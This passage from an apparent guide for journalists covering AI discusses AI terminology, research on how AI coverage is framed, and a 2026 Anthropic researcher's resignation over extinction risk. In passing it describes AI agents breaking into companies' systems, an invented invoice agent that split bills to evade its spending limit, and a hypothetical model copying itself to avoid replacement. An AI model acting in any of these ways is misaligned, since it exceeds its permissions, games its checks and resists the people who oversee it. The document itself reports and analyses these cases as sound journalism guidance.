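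Sources correct themselves too, and sometimes less openly. Weil's post disappeared, leaving other people's accounts of the argument, which differ slightly. The Decoder quotes Bloom as calling the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", while Futurism's *Do the Math* has "a dramatic misrepresentation", a more serious accusation. Hugging Face edited its timeline after publication. Reporters should save a dated copy of any post, table or system card they rely on and check the live version again just before the story runs. If the source changes later, they can use the saved copy to tell whether the reporter made a mistake or the information changed, and the correction can say which.

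## Choosing words, voices and frames

Even with the facts of an AI story right, the writer still has to decide what to call the system, which verbs to use for what it does, which picture to run and whose views to present first. Researchers have counted many of these choices across thousands of articles, and their counts help to judge two common complaints about AI coverage. At least up to late 2024, the complaint that it repeats company hype is partly right, while the complaint that it is obsessed with killer robots is mostly wrong.

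### The word "AI"

Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, who rated media reporting at about two out of ten because journalists treat AI as a single thing. Kaiser's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* makes a similar complaint about American coverage up to November 2023. Journalists usually wrote "AI" whether they meant a chatbot or AGI, and readers filled in the rest from decades of films. Kaiser wants journalists to write either "generative AI" (systems that produce text, pictures or sound) or "artificial general intelligence".

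Calling a vague word "misinformation" is harsh, and Kaiser's two terms no longer cover all the systems that journalists report on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much more than generate text, and few people would call them AGI. Reporters can still follow the advice to be precise by saying what a system does and who runs it. "AI rejected her claim" could describe almost anything, but readers can tell who is responsible from "software that her insurer uses to spot fraud flagged her claim." Editors will keep using "AI" in headlines because it is short, so the first sentence has to be more specific.

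### Verbs and pictures

Verbs that describe AI as if it were human cause a related problem. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) cites a study by Bunz and Braghieri of four decades of medical coverage in British and American outlets. The study found that articles often presented AI as superior to human experts, and that writing about it as a person had become a habit. Nguyen and Hekman object to this mainly because it lets people escape responsibility. Readers told that "the algorithm decided" may not ask who bought it or who ignored the complaints.

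Banning every human-like verb would be a mistake, though. "Learn" is an ordinary technical term, and an agent that deletes a file has to be the subject of some verb. "Unauthorised access occurred" would have been a terrible description of the Hugging Face break-in. Describing actions before explanations, the safest approach to that incident, also helps with choosing verbs. "Sent", "deleted" and "searched" are usually safe, while "wanted", "believed" and "realised" need much more care. Some invented examples:

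| Draft | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wanted to avoid being replaced | Nobody observed a wish | The model copied its files to another server after reading that testers would replace it |
| An algorithm cut her benefits | The people in charge have vanished | The agency cut her benefits after its software flagged her claim |
| The chatbot admitted that it had lied | Generated text is not a confession | When a user pointed out the false answer, the chatbot produced an apology |
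| AI beats doctors | It compares one product with a whole profession | The program found more tumours than six radiologists did in one set of scans |

The better versions are all longer, which is a real cost in a headline and hardly any cost in the body of a story.

Pictures can undo careful wording. Nielsen mentions articles illustrated with the T-600 robot from the *Terminator* films, which influences how readers feel before they start reading. A flattering portrait of a founder on stage does the same less obviously. Better choices include a screenshot of the product, or a photo of the data centre or of a person whose claim an insurer rejected. Made-up images are not a solution. AP decided against using AI-generated photos unless they were the subject of the story, ETV Bharat reported in August 2023.

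AP was also adding a chapter on covering AI to its Stylebook, the manual that many American newsrooms follow. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have published a list of pitfalls in AI journalism. Both are useful references for reporters.

### When officials say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Section 3 gives the new name the same meaning as the existing legal term "artificial intelligence". Spam filters therefore count as "Super Intelligence", because the legal term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations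 or decisions towards goals people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

The administration has defensible reasons for renaming AI "super intelligence". Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, adds that today's systems do more than imitate or automate human intelligence. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* cites Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who called the new name "just marketing", and Simon Coghlan, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, who said that it exaggerates what current systems can do.

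The worst problem for reporters is that the name "superintelligence" was already in use for something else. By December 2026 the White House was promoting a Super Intelligence competition for children, while Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence. A reader who saw only the headlines might conclude that Sanders wanted to ban the competition, or that the White House was asking children to build the technology he wanted to ban.

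The order sets policy for the executive branch and doesn't bind companies, news organisations or the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026). Trump has talked as if it went further. In October he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would adopt the new name and promised to ban the old one in official documents "and everything else", according to Reuters' *Trump says he will ban term artificial intelligence* (2026). Earlier that month he had called anyone who used the old name the enemy. iDNES.cz's *Trump považuje za nepřítele každého, kdo nepoužívá termín superinteligence* recalls that he kept AP out of the White House after it refused to write "Gulf of America". A newsroom that keeps writing "AI" therefore breaks no rule but may risk losing some access. It should still write "AI", because most readers would misunderstand the alternative.

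The government itself isn't consistent. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that the Navy told its personnel to switch at once but to keep citing laws as Congress wrote them. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence, which would be a third usage. The federal order also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by November 28, so the official meaning may change.

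When officials call AI "super intelligence", journalists can follow the example of *US diplomats told to say 'super intelligence'*, an AP story carried by Boston 25 News, which keeps the officials' term in quotation marks and writes "AI" everywhere else. If an official says, "Super Intelligence is already in forty of our offices," changing the quoted words is never acceptable. The easiest solution is to paraphrase: "The department uses AI in forty offices, the official said." If the exact words matter, the story can quote them and add "using the administration's name for AI of all kinds".

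Spelling alone won't make clear to audiences which meaning of "superintelligence" is intended. Giella notes that the industry writes it as one word and the administration as two capitalised words, but few readers will notice the difference and radio listeners can't hear it. If an official warns that "Super Intelligence could escape our control", the reporter has to ask whether that means all AI or only systems far more capable than people, because the two warnings would be very different stories.

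### The older counts

The best-known British figures come from a Reuters Institute study that J. Scott Brennen led in 2018. According to Nielsen, the study found that nearly 60% of articles about AI in UK outlets focused on an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied AI coverage in five US newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018. Three trained graduate students coded 399 articles, drawn at random in proportion to each paper's output, so most came from *The New York Times*. The main topic was business and the economy in about 35% of the articles, and science and technology in about 24%. About 65% quoted somebody from a company, and 29% quoted a scientist. The 65% isn't directly comparable with the British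 33%, because it is a share of articles, while the British figure is a share of sources. For example, an article that quotes one executive and four professors counts as an article quoting a company, though only a fifth of its sources are from one.

Benefits appeared in 53% of the American articles and risks in 48%, so coverage was fairly even. The coders also scored how specific each mention was. Articles discussed misuse, job losses and privacy more concretely than any of the benefits, but they were vague about the threat to human existence. A reporter can improve on this by asking the person who gives the warning how the disaster would happen, step by step.

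Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021, into 14 groups based on shared vocabulary. The researchers named the groups and checked a sample of 210 articles by hand. They call the groups frames, though one built from words like "car", "driving" and "vehicle" is closer to a topic. The group on regulation and governance grew from two articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the tone became more critical over the decade. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or war, and false information. Losing control of AI wasn't among the four, so the study doesn't measure how often it came up.

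Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage, including work from several countries. Nielsen reports that most found rapidly growing coverage, an economic focus and largely positive judgements of the technology.

### Tone and sources just before ChatGPT

A newer study found more caution than hype. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, all from July 2021 to June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each one for 40 variables, with high agreement. (The Nguyen here also co-wrote the 2022 study, so the two aren't fully independent.)

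Vicsek and colleagues define hype more narrowly than everyday speech, where it can mean any exaggeration. They use it for grandiose positive language, such as a comparison with the discovery of fire, combined with rising coverage. They found little such language, usually a sentence or two linked to someone developing the product. Articles more often described how AI had fallen short of past promises, as IBM's Watson had. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings, and 90% concentrated on the present. Only five of the 208 articles raised mass job losses, and only a few raised a threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, except when somebody was criticising the idea.

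Overall, 46% of the articles stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs, but the balance depended heavily on one newspaper:

| | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

Without the *Journal*, the result reverses. Of the other 108 articles, 50 stressed costs and 37 stressed benefits. The *Journal* mostly reported on products that worked. It was no more prone to hype than the others, and some of its articles criticized hype directly.

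Tone differed even more with the choice of sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, including university researchers describing their own inventions, 71% stressed benefits. The share was 46% for articles that also quoted other people, and 12% for those that quoted no interested party or nobody at all.

A story's subject affects both whom reporters quote and how critical the story is, so the numbers don't quite show that quoting an outsider makes a story more critical. A product launch, for example, is good news and sends reporters to the company, while a wrongful arrest is bad news and sends them to a lawyer. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties still stressed drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism themselves. They did this in 38% of such articles in the *Times* and 7% in the *Journal*.

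The order in which people speak in an article also matters, though these figures record only who appears. If a chief executive opens the story by promising faster diagnoses, a doctor in the ninth paragraph will sound like an objector, even if she has used the product for a year and the executive never has. Reporters can usually avoid this by starting with someone who has used or measured the product. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those stressed costs.

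### Which dangers get covered

Existential risk made up a small part of the coverage even after ChatGPT's release. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise and categorise the harms in each article, and identified harms in 16,312 of them.

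| Type of risk | Share of articles that mentioned harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore ranked fifth of six categories, even though it also included AI-driven war. It made up under 3% of all the AI articles they collected. People who remember the coverage of those years as mostly extinction stories are probably remembering the front pages.

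These numbers are approximate. The researchers started with 12 categories and dropped six that GPT-4o sorted badly, so it is unknown where existential risk would rank among all 12. Across the categories as a whole, the model's labels matched human ones only moderately well, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Paywalls and dead links kept about three-quarters of the selected articles out of the sample.

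Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Attention to existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% each, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, covers the same period in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven standard categories and this time matched human coders much better, scoring 0.90. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. American outlets gave the least attention to deliberate misuse, at 31%, compared with 39% in Australia.

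In the United States, 43% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 36% in left-leaning ones covered misuse, but their examples differed. Right-leaning outlets warned about a government making AI "woke", and left-leaning ones about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Coverage of discrimination split in a similar way. On safety and technical failure, the right wrote about AI wiping out humankind and the left about chatbots whose guardrails break easily. Because the study puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions, its figures don't show how often extinction came up either.

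João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their argument that the newspapers presented AI as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggled for power, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. The coverage treated AI's arrival as inevitable, with only the outcome undecided. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, and that the newspapers should have given more space to people who reject the way companies are introducing AI.

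Magalhães is right that "AI is coming for your job" hides a decision that an employer still has to make. It is less clear that newspapers should have given much more room to outright resistance. Companies were, as he admits, putting AI into products people could hardly avoid, and a newspaper that played this down would have served its readers badly.

### Whether coverage is industry-led or cautious

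Nielsen concludes from the older research that industry leads AI coverage and that reporters often take its claims at face value. Vicsek and colleagues conclude that elite newspapers were cautious. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what researchers could observe in each study.

| Study | Coverage from | What it measured | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute's UK study | Up to 2018 | Whose announcements and voices fill the news | Criticism from the reporter |
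| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Topics, sources, risks and benefits | Papers that published little on AI |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | Shared vocabulary and four data risks | Loss of control and extinction |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Tone, sources and grand promises | Exaggerated fear, which didn't count as hype |
| Allaham and colleagues, both studies | 2022–2024 | Types of harm | Praise, and much paywalled journalism |

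An article can be both industry-led and cautious. If a company announces a scheduling tool, and a newspaper quotes only the company and calls the tool useful but limited, the story would count as industry-led in the British study. Vicsek and colleagues would count it as positive and free of hype. Companies had a lot of influence over what the press covered and rather less over how the press described it.

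Findings also depend on the period studied. Coverage in Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets peaked in 2018, the year of the British study. Vicsek and colleagues chose a quiet year after that peak, when several famous products had disappointed and it was easy to be sceptical. Studies of the period after ChatGPT have conflicting findings, and many coded only headlines. Headlines tend to be starker than their articles, as they were in the blackmail stories about Claude, so researchers who count headlines will find more alarm than readers of the full text would.

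There is still some disagreement over whether reporters accept claims at face value. Over half of the articles from 2021–22 mentioned shortcomings, which is hard to reconcile with uncritical coverage. But an article counts as mentioning shortcomings whether it gives them half a sentence near the end or is a whole investigation.

None of these studies includes articles published after October 2024, before AI agents broke into another company's systems and before the Coxon resignation. The finding that existential risk makes up 7% of harm coverage therefore describes past coverage. Repeating the studies will also be harder now, because a search for "superintelligence" in articles from late 2026 will pick up federal press releases about ordinary software.

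### One event under three frames

Here is an invented case. A company called Larkfield sells an AI agent that pays invoices. Outside testers ran it 300 times, and in nine runs it split a large bill in two, which put each half under its spending limit. Larkfield says it has fixed this, but nobody outside the company has tested the fix. The city of Marlow plans to use the agent from January for work that 14 clerks do today. A tired reporter files this:

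> **Rogue AI learns to cheat its bosses**
>
> Artificial intelligence has taught itself to escape human control, in a chilling glimpse of the superintelligence to come.

Almost every word needs replacing. Nobody knows whether the agent "learned" this or was following its instructions too literally, and an invoice program is no evidence about superintelligence. A business desk might write:

> **Larkfield wins city contract for bill-paying AI**
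>
> Larkfield will supply Marlow with an AI agent that pays invoices, work that 14 city clerks do today.

A reporter on AI safety would start with the test:

> **AI agent exceeded spending limit in tests**
>
> An AI agent built to pay invoices split large bills in two, putting each half under its spending limit, in nine of 300 test runs.

And a city hall reporter would look for the person responsible:

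> **Marlow to let AI pay bills before outside test of fix**
>
> Marlow plans to let an AI agent pay city invoices from January, although only the agent's maker has checked the fix for a fault that let it exceed its spending limit.

All three are accurate, but each leads naturally to a different first quote, from Larkfield's chief executive, a tester, or the city's finance director. Readers may well form different opinions of the same product. The business version is the weakest for a general audience because it leaves out the fault, which should appear by the second paragraph. The safety version should mention the fix just as early. The third is clearly best for Marlow residents because it concerns their money and mentions a decision they can influence. If the council hasn't voted yet, the lead should give the date of the vote.

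## A worked case: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On the evening of Tuesday, September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By Thursday the story had appeared on American network television, on the BBC and on news sites from Croatia to Nigeria. Reporters had a day or two to check who he was, what he could know and what the numbers reported with his story meant.

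### From one thread to world news

Coxon spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted anything, as Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* points out. According to a summary of the *Journal*'s story on the Greek site Reporter.gr, Coxon said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and that many colleagues now used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame". He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but decided that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

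His thread on X was harsher. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Minutes later, according to Mint, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees were the most concerned.

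*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported both the resignation and Hubinger's admission before dawn on Wednesday in New York. By about 24 hours after the post, Coxon had appeared on NBC, on CNN with Anderson Cooper and on Fox News with Bret Baier, according to Infobae. In its first statement, sent to CNN, Anthropic said that it had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and that the world would benefit from a legal, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. OpenAI had not responded.

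According to a Fox News media column, which Formosa Deportiva carried in Spanish, Dario Amodei later told Cooper that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, that Coxon was criticising the industry and not Anthropic, and that there was some chance of things going wrong but not such a high one. The claim that Coxon was not criticising Anthropic is hard to square with a thread that called both companies irresponsible. The obvious follow-up question to Amodei's last remark is whether he thinks "more than 10%" is high.

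Nobody seems to have published a count of articles or airtime, so the best measure of the story's size is the number of views on X. The thread had more than 100 million views within a day and more than 170 million by late September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The first Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but nobody could have known that, because one person can account for several views.

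### What was new

The warning was old. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to give much the same warning. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. The British magazine Prospect traces the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Coxon read the book at school, according to the *Journal*'s later profile of him, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

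Coxon didn't reveal anything secret either. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, quoted in Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company. Coxon also rejects the word "whistleblower". He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what the race would force it to do later. Axios still called him an "Anthropic whistleblower" in the headline of that interview, *Scoop* (2026).

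Colleagues' public agreement with Coxon was new. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed him for the *Journal*, said on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that others at Anthropic could easily have distanced themselves, but one of its top scientists confirmed the claim instead. When an employee says "my colleagues are frightened," reporters can check with the colleagues, and in this case two team leaders responded without being asked.

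Lichtenberg cites a third supporter, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and describes him as an Anthropic safety researcher. The *Journal* reported that Benton had left Anthropic in late August to join METR, and that he and Coxon had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton's opinion is still worth having because he had recently worked on safety at the company, but he was no longer an employee and he knew Coxon.

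The timing was also different, because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer and many Americans had turned against data centres. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when people hear a claim, repeat it, and find it more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma, who said something similar to far fewer people.

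### What got lost

On NBC, Coxon said current models pose no significant risk. On CNN, he said the worst they can do is hack something, and that they aren't clever enough to outwit people on the scale that extinction would require. He feared models a year away, or perhaps two or three. In a second post, Hubinger said the same about present models and wrote that he was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves.

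This changes the story a great deal. A reader who thinks the chatbot on her phone might kill her has misunderstood the warning, and may dismiss all of it when the chatbot fails at a simple task like booking a restaurant. Infobae called Coxon's statement the most important correction to the headline and put it near the top.

The first stories appeared before the interview took place, but the thread was already about the future. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) conveyed this by describing models that "could become too powerful for humans to control" in its account of the posts. Leaving out the interview is harder to excuse in later stories. On September 10, eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explained that Coxon did not see today's systems as an immediate threat to civilisation. The two pieces that *Fortune* published that afternoon, by Lichtenberg and Forlini, didn't mention this.

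Headlines also changed whose claim it was. Coxon had described what AI developers believe, but Forlini's headline presented the claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 as Coxon's own. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* kept "they believe" in its headline, though it also credited him with working on the world's most powerful AI. In Turkey, Yeniçağ promised a blood-curdling confession in its headline, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, but the article was mostly a translation of the thread, so its readers got more of Coxon's argument than AP's did.

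As part of that argument, Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination, that the summer's incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted this on the first day. Forlini's main complaint the next day was that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do. He had suggested a ban, though she was right that he gave no details, such as who would impose it or how anyone would enforce it. Leaving the suggestion out made him look as if he only wanted to frighten people.

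### One man's 10%

Hubinger wrote in his reply that "we" believe AI *could* kill everyone, and that "I personally" think the chance is above 10% in the next decade. The two claims are easy to confuse. On PBS, Ramkumar reported that a top scientist had said "we think" the chance is more than 10%, which presented Hubinger's personal estimate as the company's. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, then seemed to attribute an estimate of "roughly" 10% to Coxon. Infostart's *Egy lemondás, amely megrázhatja az MI-piacot* (2026), a short Hungarian story, correctly called the figure Hubinger's own estimate.

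The dates are just as easy to confuse. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" in his thread, which leaves about four years, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in his reply, which leaves ten. Coxon gave no probability in the thread, so "a 10% chance of extinction by 2030" would combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date.

Nolan sensibly looked for a comparison and found the AI Impacts survey of 2022, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance that losing control of AI would lead to extinction or something similarly severe. She called this close to Hubinger's figure, but the survey question had no time limit and also covered disempowerment, while Hubinger's estimate was for extinction within ten years. Hubinger was therefore much more worried than the typical researcher, but readers of the comparison would have thought him average.

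*The Indian Express*, quoted in a press review by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, argued that such figures deserve scepticism because no empirical method can produce the probability of extinction by an intelligence that doesn't exist yet. That is true, and it applies equally to a confident 0%. A story can present Hubinger's number as a measure of how worried he is, alongside a number from someone equally qualified but less worried.

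### Four outlets compared

These four accounts covered the same news for a general audience. Infobae had an advantage because it published its article after the television interviews.

| | Coxon's standing | Hubinger's estimate | Dissent | Motive | How it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani (AP) | Three years at the two companies, by his account | Missing | None | Mentions planned stock listings | Missing |
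| Nolan (*Fortune*) | Three years, OpenAI first | In his words, beside a survey | None | Discusses the listings | Defines self-improvement |
| PBS News Hour | A few years at OpenAI, months at Anthropic | Explained as a probability, with the wrong owner | David Sacks, second-hand | Asked directly | From self-training to refusing orders |
| Infobae | Very little | With his clarification | None | Says friends helped spread the thread | In Coxon's words, with examples |

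AP was the most cautious, but it was not always accurate. Understating a claim can mislead readers as much as exaggerating it. AP wrote that "some working on AI development" believe AI could threaten human life, which is milder than what Coxon had posted. It also left out Hubinger, whose reply was the best evidence that Coxon was describing his colleagues correctly.

PBS covered the most in the least time, about seven minutes. Ramkumar explained that models might train themselves and learn to reject human commands. Once they could also command drones or robots, he said, they might decide that they didn't need humans to achieve their objectives. He stressed that the worried researchers treat this as one possibility among several. On Infobae, Coxon asked viewers to imagine telling an AI to make itself stronger a thousand times in a row, faster each time. He then discussed biological weapons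 and attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither outlet explained why an AI that improves at writing software would also become good at making a virus, which is a question for a biologist.

All four were weak on dissent. PBS's only guest on the subject was the reporter with the exclusive, who knew the story well but was poorly placed to say it was overblown. On the BBC's Newsnight that evening, Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and, according to Prospect, the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton is a highly distinguished witness, but he has himself put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so viewers could learn little from his agreement about how far other experts agreed. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, would have been a useful second source.

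Coxon's standing took longest to establish. According to the *Journal*'s profile, he had a mathematics degree from Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" who wasn't known for being vocal about safety. This background makes him a good witness to how fast models were improving and what people said at work, but it gives him no special authority on biological weapons or on whether China would sign a treaty.

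Some coverage also left out Coxon's financial interest in OpenAI. Axios reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he still had equity in OpenAI. On the same day, Ramkumar told PBS viewers that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". Forlini wrote that giving up the shares shielded him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's listing, which is fair, but she didn't mention OpenAI. Reporters could have disclosed the stake in one clause, even though it's hard to say how it would influence him. A slowdown might lower its value, while damage to Anthropic might raise it.

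By late Wednesday a reporter could have written this:

> A researcher who quit Anthropic on Tuesday says AI companies are racing to build systems they may not be able to control. Jacob Coxon, who spent four months there after working at OpenAI, said today's AI poses no significant risk but that this could change in a year or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Many other researchers think the risk is much lower.

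### The critics and their targets

Prospect made the best case against the coverage. It found "remarkably" little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and a general assumption that people who make a technology must know best what it will do. The linguist Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said journalists listen in amazement to people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critics in the "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to count. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned that writing rules for an imagined future would distract from governing the technology that exists.

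Comparing the four outlets supports Bender's point about dissent. Whether Bender is also right about expertise depends on which claim a reporter is checking. Only people inside the companies can say whether AI developers are privately afraid, so reporters were right to ask them. But a pretraining researcher is not the only person who can judge whether that fear is justified, and many stories moved from the first question to the second without finding new sources. Prospect goes too far in calling both men possible "foot soldiers", since Hubinger leads the research on the problem he was describing.

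Karl Bode, a technology journalist, was much angrier. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of telling the public, with "zero evidence", that software had become conscious and was about to kill everybody. He mocked Coxon's four months at Anthropic without mentioning his years at OpenAI, and objected to *The New York Times* presenting him as a rebel whose act would "change everything". His complaint about that kind of language is fair, as is his point that Coxon produced no documents, though a confidentiality agreement may have prevented him from doing so. But Bode also distorted Coxon's views. He said Coxon believed software had become sentient, a claim that appears nowhere in the thread, and Coxon had told NBC that current models weren't a significant danger.

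The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and said that generalities would lead to terrible policy. Forlini shared some of this frustration but thought that Coxon might make it easier for others to speak, and that the public needs to hear from insiders. Reporters could have used Lorenz's criticism to ask Coxon which decision worried him most, who made it and what he thought the company should have done instead.

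Others attacked the companies' motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they wanted to slow down for purely altruistic reasons, since they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He has also long accused Anthropic of using alarm to win regulation that suits it. Coxon's resignation doesn't fit this theory well, because he gave up shares that a successful campaign might have made more valuable. Amodei's support for Coxon fits it somewhat better. Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and Amodei could limit the damage by agreeing with Coxon's warning while saying that Coxon didn't mean Anthropic, though he may also believe what he said.

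The Fox column raised the plainer difficulty that reporters who cover everything from politics to war have little idea how serious the threat is when the industry itself can't agree. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Some of the answers don't exist, but reporters can still tell readers which parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether agents broke into another company, and which are predictions.

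The coverage also had defenders. Coxon thought he had only said in public what researchers say to each other. A writer in *Der Spiegel*, quoted by Kommersant, admitted that six months earlier he would probably have taken such warnings for an attempt to get publicity through fear, but the uncontrolled hacking by AI agents had changed his mind. The *Journal* argued that employees shouting about the danger was evidence that the risks could be colossal. It is some evidence, though frightened and well-informed people have been wrong before. The claim that the press was "finally" listening is only half right, because newspapers had covered Hinton's warnings at length in 2023 but hadn't kept asking the companies about them.

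### Who helped Coxon

Within days, people on the right were calling Coxon a plant. *The Washington Post* reported that they had "little evidence" for this. It also reported his statement that he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote his announcement before posting it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, replied that "little" means some, and that the words "work", "organizations" and "before" did not rule out other kinds of help. She had no evidence of such help, but her attention to the wording was a good way to read a denial.

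Coxon told CNN that he drafted the thread in a Google document with a friend and asked other friends to repost it so it might go a bit viral. He told the *Journal* that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community. Those people, including researchers at nonprofits, quickly spread his statements. Some of the nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism. None of this contradicts what he told the *Post*, unless one of the advisers was acting for an organisation.

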